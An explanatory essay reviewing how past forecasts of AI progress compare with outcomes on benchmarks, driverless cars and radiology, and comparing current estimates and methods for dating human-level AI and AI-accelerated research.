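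The score also depends on a few close judgments. According to the version from Rethink Priorities, the research group where Levermore worked, he changed his mind about two tasks and the score moved from 0.19 to 0.21. One task was beating the best players at the strategy game StarCraft, but the forecast for that was 50%, which scores the same whether or not AI could do it. The whole change therefore came from his decision that AI could explain its moves in a game to a layman.

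OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after he published. In a comment on another copy of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he declined to rescore the tasks because that would have broken his own criteria. Each additional task counted as achieved would add 0.025 to the average score if he had treated its forecast as 10%. Two such tasks would have raised the average to 0.26, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. One likely candidate is writing a high-school history essay that earns high marks, because OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays.

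Another way to check the forecasts is to count how many events happened by their median year. By Levermore's cut-off, eight tasks had reached their median year and AI had done four of them, which is the share expected if the medians were accurate. But this count leaves out tasks whose median year had not yet arrived. These included six of the ten tasks AI had completed, so respondents had predicted those six too late.

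Grace and colleagues combined people who had named years with people who had named probabilities, so their published median dates differ from the ones Levermore used, some earlier and some later:

| Task in the 2016 survey | 50% likely by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
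| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 | Early; GPT-4 in 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they have had | 2034 | Not done by February 2023 |
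| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | About 25 years early |

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. The company ran that test itself, outside the contest, but even a much lower score would have shown that the 2050 forecast was far too late.

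The Go forecast, with its date of 2034, was for a program that could win after playing only as many games as a top professional. Respondents already knew that a program could win at Go, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, and the survey ran that May and June. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo about a hundred million, so the task measures how efficiently a program learns. The forecast is still open.

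By mid-2026, the median forecast year had arrived for 20 of the 32 tasks. Thirteen of these involve language, sound, images or code, five are games and two need a robot. By February 2023, Levermore had counted seven of the thirteen as done, but only one of the games and neither of the robot tasks. He noted that progress had been faster than expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, joked that nobody had foreseen the AI revolution except the 352 experts who took the survey. The experts did expect many advances within ten years, but they were much less accurate about which ones would happen.

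### Tests that AI passed sooner than expected

Forecasts for the Python task were less accurate in later surveys. In the summer of 2022 respondents expected AI to manage it by about 2027, three years later than the 2016 group had, but Levermore judges that AI could do it within months of the 2022 survey. In October 2023 respondents still put it about two years away. Grace and colleagues explain that AI Impacts had kept every old task on the list, whether or not its researchers thought AI had already managed it. Wording that begins "How many years" also encourages answers above zero. Some of these respondents were therefore wrong about what AI could already do, even though they publish AI research.

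The 2023 survey added harder tasks. Two were to build a website from scratch that takes payments securely, and to download an open language model and fine-tune it (train it further) until it did better on a chosen test, both without human help. Respondents gave each at least a 50% chance by 2028. Coding agents on sale in 2025 could do both kinds of work. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged slightly above the human experts' baseline on the five problems it tried from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning a small language model. Neither survey task has an official test, so the exact date is debatable. Success in 2025 also fits a forecast of 50% by 2028 reasonably well, so these forecasts were late by much less than the one for the Putnam.

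The forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, were far worse. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from people with good records in forecasting competitions. The best system then solved about 7% of the problems, and the forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was about 13%. That month Google's Minerva solved 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects (57% forecast, 68% achieved), but slightly too high for a test of whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

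Minerva wrote out its working, which can make a large difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to go step by step. A forecaster who extends the curve of past scores will miss a jump of this kind, and researchers disagree about whether anyone could learn to predict one.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Neither side moved the other much in four months, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the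 chances that each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, since all of them came from rapid progress in language models, so they were closer to one large surprise than four. If they had been independent, even the experts' figures would have implied odds of about 500 to 1 against all four happening. The participants also had bad luck with the timing because, according to Forecasting Research Institute records, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

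The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on the AI questions, but about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Most superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their skill at such questions persists from year to year, but it may not help much when the past is a poor guide and they don't know the technology.

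That panel is the institute's newer project, which began in June 2025 and surveys experts repeatedly. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test drawn from programming contests, the experts' median forecast for the best score in 2026 was 14%. A system has already scored 33%. The forecast was still too low, even though the panel consisted of specialists who were asked after ChatGPT's release and about a date only a year or so away.

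Individuals have made the same mistake. In 2023 Jessica Taylor predicted that in 2025 AI would still fail at some word puzzle that people find easy, like writing twenty words with a set pattern of repetitions. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated claims, she marks the prediction false and says she underestimated the models, especially those trained to reason.

Some records are better. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He did best on subjects he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worst where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a subject was "hot". Critics of Metaculus calculated that its crowd scored 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than saying 50% every time. Metaculus replied that the critics had used only a small part of the record, and that the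 crowd clearly beat naive guessing on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions taken together.

### Driverless cars, radiologists and other early dates

In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. No Tesla had done so by then. In 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but the company's first robotaxi service did not open until June 2025, in Austin, with a few cars that each carried an employee in the passenger seat. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. It never did, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing the system.

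Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, after years of mapping and testing. Expanding to several more cities took another five years. A forecast that driverless cars would exist by 2020 was therefore right, but a forecast that most people would be using them by then was badly wrong. The 2016 survey's date for truck drivers, 2027, falls between these two kinds of forecast. It is the date by which machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people, even if nobody buys them.

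Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto in late 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Programs now match specialists at finding some conditions in some kinds of scan. But American hospitals employ more radiologists than in 2016 and have trouble recruiting enough. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

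Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which ones to order, talk to doctors and patients, and take responsibility for the result. A program that finds one disease well does not replace someone who must notice everything else on the scan. Hinton's ten-year forecast ends in late 2026. It covered only reading scans, but he assumed this was the whole job when he advised people to stop training radiologists.

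Company leaders have since made many claims with short deadlines:

- In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By the definitions the surveys use, it was not.
- In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the company would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. He did not say how anyone would tell.
- In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had not limited the forecast to them, and it was not true of programmers in general.

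None of the three stated a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecasts. All three also raise money or hire people based on such expectations. That does not make their claims false, but these forecasts are the most likely to reach the public, and they are not a representative sample of what informed people believed.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. They were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, most had some professional or academic experience in AI but five years or less of it, and half expected HLMI by 2030. This is how they did on five tests, according to Epoch AI. The last column divides the actual gain by the gain they predicted, so 100% would be exactly right:

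| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

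(Three of the starting scores include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open. About a third of the forecasters had answered before that.)

Epoch AI called the median forecast right "for the most part". It was very close on two tests, but gains on two others were well above the forecast, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was only about half the forecast. Epoch AI assessed the OSWorld forecast before a correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Some forecasters who guessed too low on Cybench had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, since skill at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny.

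The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

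By contrast, they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Many had doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help towards such a weapon. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts' Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone.

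Some participants had published a much more detailed forecast. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is a scenario in which companies automate their own research by 2027. When its authors graded it, they found that AI had progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace they had described, which they later revised to "more like 75%". A year of progress in the scenario would take 18 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. Although the authors had an obvious reason to grade themselves leniently, they still found that they had predicted progress too fast. In the AI Digest survey, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of its staff did worst on RE-Bench and another on SWE-bench Verified, each time because they expected more progress than happened.

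They still did well compared with everyone else, though. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. A colleague, Eli Lifland, kept his own place anonymous because he was in charge of resolving the questions and chose the scoring method. A forecast at 65% or 75% of the right pace may still be better than most alternatives. Steinhardt's forecasters, for example, had expected a gain of about 6 points on MATH, and the actual gain was 43.

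### Are scores underestimated and effects overestimated?

It is tempting to conclude that people underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how fast it will change the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, made a similar point: models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics do. The resolved forecasts support this only in part:

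| | Sooner or higher than forecast | Later or lower than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and demonstrations | MATH, MMLU, the Mathematical Olympiad, the Putnam, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, OSWorld | SWE-bench Verified, resistance to tampered images, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, the pace in *AI 2027* |
| Effects in the world | Revenue of AI companies | Driverless cars, radiologists' jobs, share of code written by AI, public concern |

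Most of the striking cases fall in the top-left and bottom-right boxes, which fits the pattern, but different people made those two sets of forecasts. Survey respondents and tournament forecasters, who mostly had no stake in the answer, underestimated the test scores. Most of the forecasts that predicted effects too early came from company leaders and one prominent inventor of the technology. The pattern might have been reversed if Musk had forecast MATH scores and the superforecasters had forecast robotaxis.

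The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because the same people answered both kinds of question. They were roughly right about tests but wrong in both directions about effects. If the pattern had held, they would have overestimated revenue, but they underestimated it by almost half. Revenue may be a special case, because a company can sell subscriptions long before its customers change how they work, so revenue reflects what people will pay to try AI as well as what AI does for them.

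The tournament's results hint that the second half of the pattern has little to do with AI. Participants were also too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Someone has to finance and build these plants, as with fleets of cars, whereas a company can raise a test score by releasing one new model.

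The safer rule is that forecasters have tended to expect achievements too late where a better language model was enough by itself, and too early where other people had to build, approve or get used to something. Robotics fits the second group even in the laboratory, since engineers have to make hands as well as software. Revenue is the main exception to this rule.

### What near forecasts say about human-level AI

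The AI Digest forecasters were about right on tests, and their median year for HLMI was 2030, but their accuracy on tests doesn't show whether to believe that date or a later one. The AI Futures Project noted that one might "naively" conclude from these results that AI was on track for 2030. In the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the next year's scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but by too little to mean anything.

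The two groups may agree about the tests but disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree partly about how much rising benchmark scores reflect progress towards HLMI. Each problem in RE-Bench, for example, comes with starting code and a score that quickly shows whether a change helped, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

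Test scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability. Test questions leak into training data, and Sarma and colleagues report evidence of this across widely used tests. Companies also choose which tests to aim at. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's whole job is to raise the score. Results on such a test are easier to forecast because forecasters can count on someone trying hard to pass it. HLMI requires AI to do all the tasks that people do at work, and nobody is trying nearly as hard on most of those.

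Scores on leading tests also often reach their ceiling within about two years, so a forecaster who predicts them well has shown skill over only a year or two, on a quantity that was already changing. Forecasting HLMI means looking ten or thirty years ahead to something that has never happened. Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones, and found none either way.

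The tournament was partly designed to find such a link. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their views on long-term dangers, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero. However, the comparison covered views on risks, not dates, and 38 questions, many about events that were always unlikely, may be too few to identify skilled forecasters. Extending each trend also did better than the typical individual participant, so there may have been little skill to detect.

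Results on nearer achievements can still count against a particular argument for a date. Anyone who expected human-level AI to be far off because machines would struggle with olympiad mathematics for another decade has lost that reason. The results don't weaken the position of someone who always thought olympiad problems were a poor guide, and who can point to the radiologists. Testing that position requires resolved questions about work and the economy. The tournament's next set, due in 2030, includes the share of people in the labour force in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software and information services.

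## Forecasts of the date since 2020, and why they differ

Predicted dates for human-level AI have moved much earlier since 2020, but in 2026 well-informed people still gave dates from 2027 to 2050. They disagreed about how fast AI was improving and were forecasting different events, and some assumed that nobody would slow the work down.

### The expert panel and its disputed percentage

In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave the same chance. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, these medians imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by each group's median year.

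The announcement gives two different definitions. The main text sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is much harder.

The panel has also forecast twice, nine months apart, how AI will score in 2040 on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society. Electricity is an 8 on this scale and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the average expected score rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

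A result from the panel's first survey, in 2025, caused an argument about wording. Panelists considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes every software engineer. In the "slow" one, it is little more than a useful assistant. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

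Readers on an online forum raised two objections. First, panelists could only say which of the three scenarios would be closest to reality, so choosing "rapid" did not mean expecting everything in it. Second, the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a share of votes rather than a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will vote for "rapid" could answer 23%, even though she is sure it won't get the most votes. Another expert could give the same answer because he thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will vote for it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

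The institute accepted the criticism and reworded *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which now gives the 23% as an expected share of panelists. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because respondents estimate the probability that a majority will agree. Their answers are still forecasts of what experts will say, though, and experts might take years to agree about a system that already exists.

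### Metaculus and the safety leaders

According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus users' average forecast of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five over four years. That shift has since partly reversed. In the 11 months to July 2026, the median date for meeting the "weakly general" checklist moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. The median for the stricter "general" checklist moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032.

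AI systems were setting records on most tests during that time, so forecasters may have been reacting partly to the question's detailed criteria. The "weakly general" checklist still relies on the standard of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019, and companies have little reason to build one system that meets all four criteria and then prove that it does. Some forecasters may also have expected more progress than they saw.

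A February 2026 survey gave a date close to Metaculus's later one. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting on existential risk, asked attendees for the year by which they thought AGI would be 50% likely. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The median among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers was 2033, and the middle half of answers ranged from 2031 to 2036. Several said their dates were later because of robots, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer-based jobs alone.

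That narrow range shows only how closely the attendees agreed. A single person's uncertainty can be far wider. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for predicting early dates, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

### The AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast several milestones on the way to human-level AI and beyond it. Three of them matter here:

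- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

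In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August, then much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. In that update, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had previously been about 2030.

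These forecasts are conditional. Until August, some members of the group had allowed for government intervention and others had not. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. On that assumption, a forecaster might give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. If the same forecaster also sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, their unconditional forecast is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

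By then a slowdown was a serious possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

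### What company leaders say

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has repeatedly changed his forecast for AGI. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might come around 2030 or sooner. In October his estimate was two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. Outlets report his earlier figures differently, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

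Hassabis's standard for AGI is among the strictest. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

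His co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, Inc. Russia reported. Researchers had just announced several scientific results obtained with AI, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic produced with its model Claude. By 27 November the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks, but mathematicians had yet to digest it.

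Other leaders set earlier dates and have mostly kept to them. In January 2025 Amodei expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk gave a chance of about 100% that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

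Company leaders' recent forecasts have held up fairly well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor of one to three gives two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035. But Todd examined 18 months of mostly short-range claims, and nobody knows whether the same correction works for longer ones.

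| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| The same, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus, "general" | July 2026 | One system meets the stricter checklist | Median October 2032 |
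| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 roles | Median 2033 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | July 2026 | One system meets the easier checklist | Median August 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if nobody slows development | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

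### A date from the brain

Most of these people estimate the date by judgment, but two kinds of model try to calculate it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known model, "biological anchors", in 2020. She used it to forecast transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Like Moravec, she started from the brain's computing power. But he had asked when a computer could run a mind, whereas she asked when somebody could afford to train one:

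1. The brain performs about 10^15 operations a second.
2. A person reaches adulthood in about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, repeating all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution would take about 10^41.
3. Between these, she estimated how much data a neural network of roughly the brain's capacity would need for its training. She put most of her weight on these middle estimates.
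4. For each year, she estimated the largest training run that somebody would pay for. The chance of transformative AI by that year is the weight on all the requirements that such a run would meet.

To see how this produces a date, suppose the largest affordable run in 2025 is 10^27 operations and budgets double every two years. Suppose also that hardware prices halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms halve the operations needed at the same rate. Together these trends multiply what a developer can achieve by 2^(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4), or about 2.5, each year. A requirement of 10^30 operations becomes affordable in about 2033 and one of 10^33 in about 2040. Each further thousandfold increase in the requirement adds nearly eight years, and more once budgets stop growing faster than the economy.

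Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest. Her lowest anchor, the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, has already proved too low as a literal estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times that amount, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach, arguing that brains and computers use their operations so differently that the number one needs is almost no guide to the number the other needs.

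Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses the same budgets but estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors shrink as developers use more computing power. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the approach's default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Those settings extrapolate past trends and don't represent what Epoch's staff believe overall.

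### A date from the length of tasks

The other common method extrapolates what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, times skilled people on software tasks of different lengths and gives the same tasks to AI systems. Systems usually fail more often on longer tasks. METR fits a curve to each system's results, and the system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

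In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. A work-year is about 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The doubling time was about seven months over the years since 2019, but several recent estimates put it at about four:

| Length of task | Doublings from 16 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
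|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |

The extrapolation begins where measurement becomes unreliable, since METR warns that its current tasks don't give reliable readings above 16 hours. The problem remained in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

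A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. From there, horizons would reach a work-year in mid-2029 at the faster rate and in autumn 2031 at the slower one.

The expert panel expected much slower progress than either trend implies. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that a system would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes about 1.4 doublings, which would happen by early 2027 even if each took seven months. METR published the Mythos result only three days before the survey closed, so most panelists had probably based their answers on an older figure of 1.5 hours. That would explain some of the difference, but even from 1.5 hours the slower trend reaches eight hours by mid-2027. The experts' date for AGI may therefore be too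 late for the same reason as their date for the eight-hour mark.

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what length of task counts as human level. The AI Futures Project called this a huge weakness in August, and doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. It therefore gave most weight instead to how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the model assumes that this speedup minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

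Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made these engineers twice as fast, that the gain over their speed without AI was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19 times their speed without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

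The forecast date depends heavily on the present speedup from AI, which nobody knows well. METR's own study of programmers found a speedup factor between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks that is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a typical factor of 4, but they may well have overstated it. Lowering the starting value from 2 to 1.04, with everything else unchanged, moves the date from 2028 to 2030.

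A third version extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and gave nearly the same date as the other two, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the three methods are not independent, because the same people made them. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before choosing his inputs.

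### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasters disagree most about feedback. If AI does useful AI research, better AI arrives sooner and does more research in turn, which is a more gradual form of Good's intelligence explosion. Those who expect strong feedback think progress will be faster than today's trends suggest. People have argued about this for years with little evidence, and METR (2025) found significant disagreement even about what the existing measurements implied.

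On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of eleven weeks spent examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR used an index that combines many tests into one score. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, estimates of this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

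METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and it was the main reason they changed their dates. Three months earlier, they had judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

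Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, drew a similar conclusion. He pointed to METR's estimate and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. According to a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at roughly one in three if the current pace continued. His forecast is unlikely to be an advertisement for AI companies, since he wants them, including OpenAI, to suspend part of their research.

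Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed key evidence from the public version, including the data behind METR's finding that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but noted its finding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

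The 80% is also only a guess, and the lowest estimates suggest almost no acceleration. If the true figure for the overall pace were 1.1, the same reasoning would put AI's contribution at 8%, not 70%. AI had also already helped to build the systems behind the recent measurements, so the four-month doubling time for task lengths includes part of the acceleration. Halving it because of METR's report would count that part twice.

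### What could hold it back

People who hold the slow view mainly argue that test results are the wrong thing to extrapolate, which could be true even if AI keeps improving. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the popular projections with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than the projections imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap was widening.

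His explanation is that a test needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Real work has unclear goals, missing information and colleagues who change their minds. METR's index for Anthropic has the same limitation, because most of its tests have clear goals and checkable answers. Progress could therefore have nearly doubled in pace on such tests but not on messier work.

Naam's evidence could understate AI's progress. If engineers give AI harder jobs as it improves, its success rate will rise more slowly than its ability. His case for the slow view also relies mainly on internal records from two companies and uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has not published enough detail. The fast view draws mainly on the internal records of a third company.

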